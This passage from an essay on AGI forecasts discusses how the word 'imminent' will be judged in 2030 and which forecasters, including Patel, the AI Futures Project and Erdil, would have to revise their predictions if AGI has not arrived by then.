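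The word "imminent" will be hard to apply in 2030. Someone who then expects AGI in 2032 will call it imminent, and the essay's writer may look at the same systems and disagree. The expert panel's more detailed definition would be a fairer test of whether AGI exists.

If AGI doesn't exist by 2030, Patel's forecast will have failed and the AI Futures Project will have a lot to explain, much more than Erdil, who gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving before 2029. The AI researchers whose median was 2047 would hardly need to change their forecast, because they didn't expect AGI that early.
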